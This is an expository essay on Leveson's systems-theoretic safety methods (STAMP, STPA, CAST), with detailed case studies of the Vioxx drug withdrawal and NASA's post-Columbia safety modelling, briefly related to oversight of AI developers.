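# AI governance and regulation modelled as safety control structures

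## Safety treated as a control problem: the terms and the method

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants and also applied it to public water supply and drug regulation. In this model, accidents result from inadequate control, which means that a person, institution or machine responsible for keeping a process within safe limits failed to do so. Analysts draw the organisations around a hazardous technology as a safety control structure, a hierarchy in which each level acts on the level below and gets information back from it. Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models are part of such a hierarchy, with a board, executives and safety staff inside the company and auditors, regulators, courts and legislators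 outside it.

### From chains of events to control

People usually explain an accident by tracing back the chain of events that led to it. In an example from Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for engineers, moisture gets into a pressure tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts at its operating pressure, and fragments injure people. On this view, preventing the accident means breaking the chain at some point, for example with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank.

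Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, accepted that explaining an accident as a chain of events works for broken parts in fairly simple machines. One of her objections was that the investigator chooses the links. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to fly the Rozo approach, then typed "R", the code for a different radio beacon, into the flight computer, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the first of these undisputed events led to the second, including a skipped cross-check by the crew, a mismatch between the approach chart and the computer's database, thin training by the airline, and the lack of any worldwide standard for such databases. Each fully explains the sequence, so the choice among them may reflect the investigator more than the crash. Investigators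 looking for someone to blame tend to stop at the first suitable person. After American fighter jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, investigators counted 130 factors. The only person to face a court martial was an air traffic control operator, who was acquitted.

Event-chain models are also poor at explaining accidents in which no component fails. In a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. A sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped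 into the air. Every component, including the software, had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. The plant needed a rule that linked two of its parts (water must flow whenever catalyst enters) and a way to enforce it.

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety and reliability are different properties. Her example is a gun that is equally reliable when fired in an empty desert or a crowded mall, but not equally safe. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but its safety depends on what surrounds it.

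Chains of events also show slow decline poorly. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, managers under pressure to cut costs had switched off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce before the gas leak of December 1984. No single decision made the plant dangerous. Leveson argues that if a worker had not left a disk out of a pipe during a washing job, something else would have set off an accident. She follows the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who described organisations under competitive pressure as migrating towards the edge of safe operation, which safety researchers call drift.

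### One control loop

Leveson's basic unit is the safety constraint, whereas older models used the event. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must not violate. For example, the pressure in a reactor must stay below a set value, and a ferry must not sail with its car-deck doors open. A controller is any person or thing responsible for enforcing the constraint. It influences the process through control actions and learns about it through feedback. Its process model is what it believes about the state of the process and how the process behaves. A machine's process model is just the values and rules in its program.

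A room thermostat has all of these in simple form. Its process model contains the current temperature, the temperature the occupant has set, and perhaps a rule or two about how heating changes a room. When the current reading falls below the set temperature, the thermostat switches on the heater. As the room warms, the sensor's readings update the process model, and the thermostat switches the heater off when the reading reaches the set temperature.

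Drawing on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, Leveson gives four conditions that any controller must meet: it needs a goal, a means of affecting the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. These conditions also apply fairly well to institutions. A regulator with a clear mandate and excellent data still cannot affect the process if it has no power to halt a product. Without inspectors, even a regulator with sweeping powers cannot observe the process.

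Leveson stresses the process model because she finds that accidents involving complex, interacting components most often come from a mismatch between the model and the facts. The captain of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring wrongly believing that the doors were shut. In NASA's Mars Polar Lander, false signals from the unfolding legs registered as touchdown, and the software shut off the descent engines some 40 metres above the surface. A process model can be wrong from the start, or become wrong later when feedback is missing, incorrect, misread or, because every loop has time lags, out of date. Leveson therefore repeats the principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Feedback can also arrive promptly but measure the wrong thing. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators took a signal to mean that a valve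 had moved, when it showed only that power had reached the valve.

Managers have process models too. An oil refinery manager needs to know how well staff maintain the safety equipment, how much training they have had and whether they follow the safety requirements. The chief executive of the parent company needs less detail about each refinery and a broader view of them all. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies ordinary management terms to the same control loop. The controller has responsibility, its authority is the set of control actions it may take, and accountability works at least partly through feedback.

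### The hierarchy

Every controller above the physical process has other controllers below it, so the control loops form layers. Leveson's generic diagram, based partly on Rasmussen's work, shows a regulated industry in the United States.

Congress and the state legislatures are at the top level. They pass laws and set up and fund regulators, and they learn how well this works from government reports, hearings, lobbying and accidents. The next level consists of regulatory agencies, industry and user associations, insurers, unions and courts, which influence companies through regulations, standards, certification, penalties or the threat of a lawsuit. Company management turns these into a safety policy, internal standards and budgets, and receives status reports, risk assessments and incident reports in return.

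Leveson draws the hierarchy twice, once for development and once for operation. In development, project managers pass standards and design constraints to the engineers who design, build and test the product, and the engineers send back hazard analyses and test reports. In operation, managers issue work instructions to the people who run the process, either by hand or through automated controllers, and receive problem reports, audits and change requests. The two sides may answer to different officials. At the US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, one group certifies aircraft designs and another supervises the airlines.

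A manufacturer must tell its customers which assumptions its safety analysis rests on, and customers must report how the product behaves in use. For example, the designers of heart pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors began to use pacemakers in children, the safety analysis did not fit these new patients.

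No step in this method depends on machinery, so it also applies to organisations. Leveson analysed the *E. coli* contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, by assigning a duty to each institution. The federal government must ensure that a national public health system exists and works. The province must create regulators, fund them and check on them. The local utility must add enough chlorine and measure how much remains in the water. This measurement gives quick but rough feedback, while laboratory samples are slower but more accurate. When Leveson wrote, the dominant organisational theories were Normal Accident Theory and the study of High Reliability Organizations, which disagree about whether accidents in complex systems are inevitable. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) criticise both for narrow definitions,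 ambiguity about key concepts and confusing reliability with safety.

### What counts as control

In STAMP, "control" covers much more than command. A door that cuts the electric circuit when someone opens it is a very dependable control. Manufacturing procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts, company culture and individual self-interest are also controls. Leveson and Thomas add that an organisation partly controls its members' behaviour through the incentives it gives them. According to one explanation of the financial crisis cited in Leveson's book, a control disappeared when investment banks became public companies, even though no one repealed a rule, because the people taking risks lost a personal reason for caution and the risk passed to shareholders who had little hold over them.

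A higher level can also control loosely, by setting objectives and leaving the method to the level below. Leveson, borrowing the terms of aerospace management, calls this a move from oversight to insight. Loose control works only if the higher level states its priorities explicitly and gets feedback on whether the lower level meets them. The accident reports on the loss of a Milstar military satellite and two Mars probes all list a poor transition from oversight to insight among the causes.

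A control loop that looks sound on paper can fail because of an organization's culture. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, company audits had found serious risks, but no one intervened. Assessments of the refinery's culture agreed that staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems to their superiors.

In Leveson's view, a safety control structure need not include government, as long as someone suitable holds each responsibility. She would prefer company management to hold most of them, since it directly controls design and operation, but she says government has to step in where companies cannot or will not meet their responsibilities to the public.

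### STPA, with a food inspector as the example

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses the model to look for accidents before they happen. It has four steps, illustrated here with an invented case in which a government inspector oversees a factory that makes chilled cooked meals.

The analyst begins with losses and hazards. A loss occurs when stakeholders lose something they value, here the health of customers. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with a nuclear plant, where engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind. For the factory, the hazard is that meals containing *Listeria*, a dangerous bacterium, leave the building. Whether anyone then falls ill depends on refrigerators and customers that the factory does not control. Inverting the hazard gives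 a safety constraint, that no meal leaving the factory may contain *Listeria*. Another constraint requires that, if one does, somebody must notice and withdraw the batch. The handbook advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard should specify what unsafe means.

The next step is the control structure, in which the food agency directs the inspector, the inspector acts on the factory manager, and the manager directs the workers on the line. The inspector can order the line to stop, lift that order, or order a clean-up. Her feedback comes from oven temperature logs, laboratory tests on swabs, and what she sees on visits.

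The analyst then considers how each control action could produce the hazard. STAMP recognises four kinds of unsafe control action: the controller omits a necessary action, takes an action that causes the hazard, takes the right action too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why a sensible controller might do any of these things. The table gives at least one example of each for the inspector.

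| Unsafe control action | In the factory | A scenario that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Swabs show *Listeria* on the packing line and the inspector issues no stop order. | The laboratory reports only to the factory's quality manager, who puts the result down to a sampling error. |
| Wrong | The inspector orders workers to hose out the drains, and the spray carries bacteria onto open trays. | She believes that the line is empty at that hour, and the shift pattern has changed. |
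| Mistimed | The stop order arrives when the week's meals are already in the shops. | The test takes five days and the factory ships within two. |
| Too short or too long | She lifts the order after one clean swab, and bacteria from a floor drain return to the line. Or she keeps the line shut while raw chicken goes on arriving, until the cold store overfills and warms. | She swabs only surfaces that workers have just cleaned. In the other case, nobody sends her the cold-store temperatures. |

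The scenarios also have to cover correct actions that others don't carry out, as when the inspector rightly stops the line and the night shift restarts it. Each scenario points to a requirement. For example, the laboratory should send results to the inspector as well as the factory, and the factory should hold each batch until its test is complete. Firing the inspector would not fix any of these problems, because a successor would get the same feedback.

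### CAST and STECA

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) explains a loss that has already happened. The analyst records the hazard and the events just before the loss, documents the control structure that existed, examines the physical process, and then works upward through the structure's levels. At each level, the analyst tries to find out why the controllers' actions made sense to them, given what they believed.

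Leveson describes the result for the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, a case that includes real inspectors. Workers were restarting a reactor after a short maintenance stop and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with fresh catalyst pellets and produced gas. An automatic device closed to keep liquid out of the flare system, as its designers intended, and this trapped the gas. The operators raised the heat when it was already too high and did not respond to the alarms. They had no training in start-ups and thought alarms and pressure swings were normal at that stage. Like the plant's designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this to be true, but the composition of the catalyst had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

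Higher up, Shell's managers had let operators without enough experience write the start-up instructions, and no safety engineer had reviewed them. The Dutch regulators relied on companies to identify their own shortcomings, at least partly because they lacked resources. Their annual inspections checked that the right documents existed, with a few spot checks on practice, and the regulators tolerated conduct that they might have classed as violations. Investigators who stopped at operator error would have missed most of this.

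Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is used earlier than either of the other methods, when the system may exist only as a written description of how people intend to run it. The analyst identifies the controllers, control actions and feedback in the text, then looks for duties assigned to nobody, decisions that rest on information nobody collects, and processes with two controllers and no rule for when they disagree. STPA can also start at this stage, but STECA works directly from the text, so it suits statutes and company policies, which are descriptions of this kind.

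### The evidence so far, and the interest from AI

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Among those techniques is HAZOP, in which a team searches a design for possible deviations from intended operation. In a 2026 article, Leveson is more cautious. She concedes that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. She relies mainly on one study of a carbon dioxide removal unit in a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team listed 436 actions but missed a condition, involving the supply of seal gas, that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size found the condition in less than half the time, without knowing about the fire. This is respectable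 evidence, but it comes from one plant and is reported by the method's inventor. The fire also provided a check on the results that an analysis of a ministry or a board of directors rarely gets.

This approach probably appeals to people who study AI oversight because it does not treat accidents only as component failures. Leveson observes that software seldom fails the way a valve does. It usually does what its developers intended, and that behaviour turns out to be unsafe in its setting. Trained AI models fit the idea of component failure even less well, since nobody writes a complete specification that a model could violate. Oversight of these models also combines company policies, voluntary promises, contracts, reputation and some law. A notion of control that includes incentives and culture can put all of these on one diagram, which prompts analysts to ask questions such as whether each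 body can stop anything and whether it would learn in time that it should.

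## Drug regulation as a control structure: the Vioxx case

Leveson's group tried the method on a whole regulated industry by studying Vioxx, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of heart attacks and strokes. *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety* (Leveson, Couturier and colleagues, 2012) uses STAMP to identify which controls had been too weak and assess whether the law that Congress passed afterwards would strengthen them. It draws on larger models from Couturier's master's thesis, *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP* (2010).

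### From approval to withdrawal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999 for arthritis, short-term pain and menstrual cramps. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Researchers hoped Vioxx would do so less often, so the FDA gave it a fast, six-month review. At the time of approval, an FDA reviewer had already noted a theoretical risk of heart attacks and asked for more data. The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the transcript of a November 2004 hearing, documents much of what followed.

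Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen in about 8,000 rheumatoid arthritis patients. Half took naproxen and half took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, at least twice the usual dose. Vioxx cut serious stomach problems by more than half. But The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* reports that 0.4 per cent of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent on naproxen. Speakers at the hearing put the increase at fivefold. Because no group took a placebo, the trial could not show whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it, as aspirin does. Merck concluded that naproxen was protective, partly because two trials in patients with memory problems had found no difference between Vioxx and placebo.

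Merck had the VIGOR results in March 2000 and sent them to the FDA in June. The agency's outside advisers discussed them in February 2001, but the drug's label, which officially describes its uses and risks, did not change until April 2002. The new label listed the heart findings under "Precautions" rather than the stronger heading "Warnings". It also advised against taking the high dose for more than five days.

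David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, meanwhile spent nearly three years studying patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian healthcare organisation. He found that patients on high doses of Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death of patients on the rival drug Celebrex, and that patients on low doses had 1.5 times the risk, as he told the senators in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004). He presented these results in August 2004. A month later the board monitoring APPROVe, a Merck trial on colon polyps, reported that patients on an ordinary dose of Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than patients on placebo, with the difference appearing after 18 months of use. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September, when about two million people were taking it.

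### Estimates of the harm

Heart attacks are common among older people, so nobody can identify the ones that Vioxx caused. Researchers instead estimate the number by multiplying the total time patients spent on the drug by the usual rate of heart attacks and by the proportional increase in risk from Vioxx. The estimate is very sensitive to that increase. If Vioxx doubles the rate of heart attacks, it causes twice as many extra heart attacks as it would if it raised the rate by 50%.

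The lowest estimate, 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003, came from an FDA memo based on Graham's study, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*. Graham called this extremely conservative. Using the risk levels from VIGOR and APPROVe, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 cases and thought that 30 to 40 per cent of those people had probably died. *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reported that a study published two months later gave almost the same range for serious heart disease. The cardiologist Eric Topol estimated up to 160,000 cases, but he included strokes.

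Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told the senators that all these estimates were "just speculation". Sandra Kweder, acting director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, objected that the deaths were calculated with a mathematical model, and that the same share of patients had died in both arms of VIGOR. The abstract of Couturier's thesis gives an estimate of 27,000 deaths from Vioxx. That is close to the memo's total for heart attacks and sudden deaths together, so it probably overstates the deaths. The memo's figure may itself be too low if it used Graham's comparison with Celebrex, because FDA advisers concluded in February 2005 that Celebrex raises heart risk too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* (2007).

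### Risk on both sides of the decision

Leveson and colleagues point out that drug regulators, unlike the operators of most engineered systems, cannot ensure safety by doing nothing, because the absence of a drug can harm the people who need it. Their goal for the system is safe and effective medicines that improve the long-term health of Americans. They name two kinds of loss: a treatment damages a patient's health, or a patient does not get a treatment that he or she needs. They derive three hazards from these losses.

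- An unsafe drug reaches the public, for example because the label is wrong, or because nobody responds when evidence of harm appears after approval. Unacceptable risks to volunteers in trials also belong here.
- People take drugs unsafely, in the wrong dose or combination, or because a doctor or pharmacist chose the wrong one.
- Patients do not get an effective treatment they require. Perhaps no company developed it, the FDA delayed or refused it, the manufacturer withdrew it, or the patient could not afford it.

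Leveson and colleagues suggest that "safe" in medicine might mean an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. "Unsafe", a word the later handbook discourages, is therefore a judgement here, so two controllers can agree about every side effect of a drug and still disagree about whether the hazard exists.

The third hazard was real for Vioxx. Gilmartin said that stomach bleeding linked to this family of painkillers killed 15,000 people a year in the United States, and Kweder said that Vioxx was the only one with a clear-cut stomach benefit. The advisers who met in February 2005 agreed unanimously that Vioxx and two similar drugs raised heart risk. Most still wanted the FDA to permit sales, with strong warnings and limits on advertising.

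The FDA does not receive equally good information about the first and third hazards. The Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007) relays the view of critics who think the agency has historically been too cautious, perhaps because Congress generally investigates the approval of bad drugs and not the failure to approve good ones. In STAMP terms, which the report does not use, the FDA gets strong feedback about approving bad drugs and weak feedback about failing to approve good ones. For example, side-effect reports do not include a patient who dies of a bleeding ulcer while a better drug waits for approval.

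### Who could act, and on what information

Leveson and colleagues drew the control structure as it stood before any reforms. It runs from Congress down to patients, with separate lines for control and information, and also includes insurers, journals, investors, researchers and patient groups. The table shows the main line of control.

| Controller | What it could do | How it learned about the drug |
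|---|---|---|
| Congress | Set the FDA's budget and legal powers, hold hearings | FDA reports, pressure from industry and patient groups |
| FDA Office of New Drugs | Approve the drug, decide on label changes | Merck's trials, outside advisers, the safety office |
| FDA Office of Drug Safety | Recommend action | Reports of side effects, its own studies |
| Merck | Run trials, advertise, withdraw the drug | Trial results, sales, side effects reported by doctors |
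| Doctors | Prescribe the drug or something else | The label, journals, Merck's sales staff, patients |
| Patients | Take the drug, stop, or ask for it | Advertising, doctors, their own symptoms |

The analysis records each controller's responsibilities, the context in which it makes decisions, its process model, and the unsafe control actions it could take. Doctors, for example, must weigh the risks of treating and not treating, keep up with the evidence, and report suspected side effects. But they have little time to read the original data, sales representatives visit them often, and some patients ask for drugs they have seen advertised. A doctor who believes a drug is safer than it is will prescribe it too freely.

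The 2012 paper does not analyse the Office of New Drugs this way, but the same headings can be applied to it using the testimony. The office's process model was that the heart risk came with the high dose. Kweder supported this belief with the two trials in patients with memory problems and a comparison with naproxen in 6,000 arthritis patients on a lower dose, who had very few heart problems. But that comparison lasted three months, and in APPROVe the difference began only after 18 months. Graham's study offered a different kind of evidence, but he testified that managers pressed him to change his conclusions, arguing in part that the FDA was not contemplating a warning against the high dose. If his account is right, the office needed this feedback but was asking for it to match what the office already believed. Kweder said that disagreement is part of science and that the two offices worked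 extremely closely.

### The gap analysis

A gap analysis checks a control structure for responsibilities that nobody holds. Leveson and colleagues divided the system goal into smaller ones, such as timely safety testing, correct labels and monitoring of drugs already on sale, and traced each to the controllers in the diagram. They checked whether each goal had at least one responsible controller, whether it had several, and whether those controllers had the means to achieve it.

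The Vioxx analysis found that every goal had an owner, and some had several. The FDA, the companies and the doctors were all responsible for watching for side effects. This overlap does no harm if the three share what they know, but if each relies on the others, a problem can go unnoticed for some time. Looking for goals without owners would not reveal this weakness, because monitoring was, on paper, the best-covered duty. Several regulators overseeing one AI developer could also come to rely on each other in this way.

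A controller can also have reasons to neglect one of its duties. Drug companies must report side effects to the FDA, and Leveson and colleagues observe that this gives the companies a reason to avoid studies that might find any. The researchers doubt that a company can oversee the safety of a drug that provides much of its income unless an independent party has strong control over the company. Doctors need independent information, but much of what they receive is marketing.

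The shared monitoring could also detect little of the harm from Vioxx. A doctor whose elderly arthritis patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect the painkiller, so such cases probably went unreported. The FDA's scientists could not depend on the agency's database of reported side effects, so they turned to Kaiser's records. No trial in progress had heart risk as its main question. When Senator John Breaux asked whether the FDA had required one, Kweder answered that any of the running trials would be informative, since heart attacks are hard to miss. One of those trials did prove informative, four and a half years after VIGOR.

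### Two loops and a delay

The diagram of controllers is static, so Leveson and colleagues added models in system dynamics, a technique for tracing how quantities raise or lower each other over time. An arrow with a plus sign means that more of one thing leads to more of another, and a minus sign means that it leads to less. When the arrows form a loop, the loop is reinforcing if an increase in one quantity leads back to a further increase in it, as with compound interest, and balancing if it leads back to a decrease.

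The prescribing model has one main reinforcing loop and one main balancing loop. In the reinforcing loop, more prescriptions increase the company's earnings, some of which pay for marketing that makes doctors more likely to prescribe. In the balancing loop, more prescriptions lead to more observed side effects, which make doctors less likely to prescribe. In principle, the two loops settle at a point where doctors prescribe the drug only when its benefits exceed its risks.

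Delay upsets this because the reinforcing loop keeps running while information is slow to reach the balancing loop. Suppose, for illustration, that marketing raises prescriptions by 5 per cent a month. If doctors learn of a danger after three months, they are writing about 16 per cent more prescriptions than at the start. If they learn after 25 months, the time between the VIGOR results and the new label, they are writing more than three times the starting number. Safety engineers would call those 25 months control latency, the time between a change in the process and the controller's response taking effect, though here it is measured from the first strong sign of the change. Kweder conceded that such label changes normally take several months at most.

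The reinforcing loop was strong in these years. Vioxx sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003, and Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing, put Merck's spending on consumer advertising at $160 million. According to Steinzor and Clune's *The Hidden Lesson of the Vioxx Fiasco*, written for an advocacy group, Merck urged its sales staff after VIGOR to avoid discussing the trial with doctors and instead use a "Cardiovascular Card", which cited older and smaller studies suggesting that Vioxx might protect the heart. Gilmartin maintained that Merck had promptly published its results, beginning with a news release in March 2000. But the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which printed VIGOR, later asked for a correction because it concluded that the manuscript had misrepresented heart problems. An outside firm gave Merck's conduct a passing grade, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck’s Vioxx Conduct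 Receives Passing Grade In Review By Outside Firm*.

The label change was meant to work through the balancing loop, but Graham testified that it had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. If so, the delay was only part of the weakness, since the label change also did little once it was made.

A second model covers the decision to withdraw a drug. A company that has spent heavily on a drug wants to keep it on sale and widen its uses, and it presses the FDA for softer labels. Fear of lawsuits gives the company a reason to withdraw the drug. Inside the FDA, the safety office pushes for a recall, and adverse studies add to the pressure. The Office of New Drugs may resist because a recall damages the reputation of those who approved the drug.

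### The 2007 Act

Congress responded with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which drew mainly on 25 recommendations from the Institute of Medicine. Leveson and colleagues added its provisions to their models one controller at a time, then combined the models and traced the effects through the whole system. They concluded that most of the changes would work as intended. The FDA could now change a label without the manufacturer's agreement and require further safety studies. These powers met the need Gilhooley (2007) identified in *Vioxx's History* for procedures that let the agency act promptly on warnings after approval. Better databases would shorten the delay in the balancing loop, although no database can record a side effect before it appears. More control over advertising would weaken the reinforcing loop. Leveson and colleagues admit that none of this was very surprising.

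Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA user fees, which let it hire more reviewers. The typical review time for urgent drugs fell from 16.3 months in 1993 to about half that by 1995, which reduced the third hazard. But the FDA also came to depend on the fees, which by 2006 supplied 59 per cent of its drug centre's budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fees came with review deadlines, and the FDA reported to Congress every year on how well it met them. The Institute of Medicine noted that safety monitoring had no such targets and might therefore get lower priority.

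The 2007 Act raised the fees and directed about a tenth of them to drug safety after approval, including $25 million a year for active surveillance. Leveson and colleagues welcomed the extra money but thought its source created a new reinforcing loop. If the people who might call for a recall feel that their budget depends on the industry, they may hesitate, which weakens one of the few balancing forces inside the FDA. Congress could have paid for monitoring out of general taxation, as the institute had recommended.

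Evidence that user fees had already damaged safety is mixed. Congress's audit office found that the share of drugs later withdrawn fell from 4.39 per cent in 1985–1988 to 1.56 per cent in 1993–1996, then rose to 5.34 per cent in 1997–2000. But the FDA pointed out that these percentages rest on only 15 withdrawals, and another study of 20 withdrawals found no link with the speed of approval. Withdrawals are also a poor measure of safety because they leave out harmful drugs that stay on sale. In a government survey, 40 per cent of drug centre staff with at least five years at the FDA thought that reviews had become less thorough, mostly for lack of time. This supports deadline pressure as an explanation better than it supports the view that officials protect the companies that pay them.

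The Act also left the safety office in an advisory role. Kweder had confirmed at the hearing that the Office of New Drugs made the final decisions, and Graham had said that his own office had no regulatory power. He argued that reviewers who have approved a drug resist evidence against it. Kweder said she did not recognise this description, but she did not object to an independent safety office. Leveson and colleagues favoured independence, arguing that every other safety measure is less effective if the safety office cannot overrule the officials who approve drugs. This conclusion predated their model. One of the colleagues, Bruce Psaty, had testified on the same panel as Graham, and Senator Max Baucus remarked that all three witnesses on the panel had doubts about the safety office's independence.

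The FDA also received many new duties, which it might lack the staff to carry out. Nearly all the changes applied to the agency, so the pressures on doctors and companies stayed the same. Neither the Act nor the institute's report addressed how certain the FDA should be of harm before it recalls a drug. Graham complained that the agency demanded 95 per cent certainty, which he compared to refusing an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80 per cent. He wrongly treats a statistical test as giving the probability that a drug is dangerous, but his question of who should bear the burden of proof remains. Gilmartin answered that observational studies like Graham's can mislead. For years, such studies had suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected the heart, and controlled trials then showed the opposite.

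### How far the models were tested

Experts from drug companies, healthcare, the FDA and universities provided the main check on the models, reviewing them individually and in two group sessions. System dynamics models can also be run as simulations and compared with historical data, and Leveson and colleagues did this for the parts where they had data. For the other parts, the data belonged to companies, had not been released because of the Vioxx lawsuits, or did not exist, so the team used the models qualitatively. This limitation recurs when analysts model institutions.

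For the 2007 Act, the arrows can show that faster detection strengthens the balancing loop. They cannot show whether $25 million of surveillance does more good than the dependence on industry does harm, because that depends on the strength of two opposing pressures. Leveson and colleagues therefore write that the new pressures "could potentially" cancel the benefit.

A later National Academies report describes the Act, together with electronic health records, as an opportunity to improve drug safety, but this is a hope rather than a measured effect. A direct test would compare the periods before and after 2007 on both the time from the first strong sign of harm to a label change and the number of useful drugs that patients lost or waited longer for.

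## Spaceflight and finance: NASA's technical authority and the fall of Bear Stearns

Leveson's group could run only parts of its Vioxx models as simulations, but a few years earlier it had built and run a complete model of safety decisions at NASA. The work followed the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. The official inquiry, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Leveson's group set out to show that analysts can model such a culture and test changes to it, as engineers do with a machine. One of her students later tried her accident method on the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns.

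### Why success raised the risk

The first model was a diagram of a few feedback loops. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) turned it into a small simulation. In the reinforcing loop, outside pressure leads NASA to launch more often, meeting the launch target raises expectations, and higher expectations bring more pressure. A larger balancing loop limits this growth, because accidents eventually reduce success. In another loop, engineers fix problems, managers become complacent because they conclude that the problems are over, and safety work loses money and priority. A later version of the diagram, in *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models* by Dulac, Owens and colleagues, adds that safety work delays launches, which increases the pressure to do less of it.

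A cut in safety work rarely causes an accident at once. Several years without an accident seem to confirm that the cut was harmless, so managers cut further. In the simulation, risk rose and fell in cycles, and it increased undetected while launches went well. Dulac and colleagues concluded that a programme needs close safety scrutiny when it appears to be highly successful, a finding they called counter-intuitive. Organisations tend instead to send reviewers where something has already gone wrong.

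The simulation was almost bound to produce this result, because the team's diagram already showed complacency as a consequence of success. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's findings separately support that assumption. The board listed reliance on past success among the causes of the accident, and noted that a 1999 assessment team had criticised the shuttle programme for treating earlier success as a reason to accept more risk.

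### Nine linked models

Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) tried to build a fuller model in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*. Their method begins with a control structure, but they found NASA's existing one "too much of a mess" to analyse and concentrated on the pressures that shape decisions. They drew on interviews with current and former staff, accident reports, books and Leveson's years of advising the agency. To keep the model intelligible, they divided it into nine submodels and tested each one before linking them. For example, the submodel for safety resources should produce a constant budget when budget and schedule pressure are switched off. The table lists the submodels as of summer 2005.

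| Submodel | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Risk | Anomalies, hazardous events and accidents |
| Launch rate | Managers' expectations, the backlog of flights, delays |
| Perceived success | How well the programme seems to be doing, judged by launches and accidents |
| Safety resources | The money and priority that safety gets in competition with launches |
| Safety staff | Numbers, skill and experience at NASA and its contractors |
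| Safety work | How well the staff find and reduce hazards |
| Learning from incidents | Which problems workers report, and whether repairs reach the underlying causes |
| Shuttle ageing | Wear, maintenance and upgrades |
| Technical authority | The workload, prestige and power of a new independent body |

The first version had a more general submodel of the safety organisation's status in place of the last row. With the group's baseline settings, concern for safety overtook concern for performance after an accident, but only until about the time the shuttle flew again. Risk dipped slightly and then resumed rising. The group also found that risk rose quickly if NASA repaired only symptoms, such as the shedding foam. Repairing only the underlying causes worked best. Doing some of each worked less well because the model assumes a fixed budget, which would then cover only partial repairs of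 both kinds.

Another comparison showed that contracting out more of NASA's work made little difference to risk up to a tipping point. Beyond it, NASA could no longer check and integrate the contractors' safety work, and risk rose steeply. Each step towards such a point looks harmless to the managers who take it. The curves compare only low, medium, high and very high levels of contracting, so they don't show what share of contracted work would reach the tipping point.

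The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a real contract with a similar history. In 1996 NASA put shuttle operations under a single main contract and moved from oversight to insight, a looser form of control that also failed on the Mars probes. A safety panel reviewed the change that November and found no unacceptable risk. In 1999, after several close calls, an assessment team sternly warned about the quality of NASA's safety work. This fits the model's pattern, though a single case is a weak test.

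### A risk analysis of the Independent Technical Authority

After the *Columbia* accident, NASA planned an Independent Technical Authority, a body of engineers who would have power over technical requirements and would not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Earlier attempts to make safety oversight independent had gone badly. After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office at headquarters but did not give its head that authority. In 1990, congressional auditors found that safety staff at the field centres got most of their funding from the activities they oversaw.

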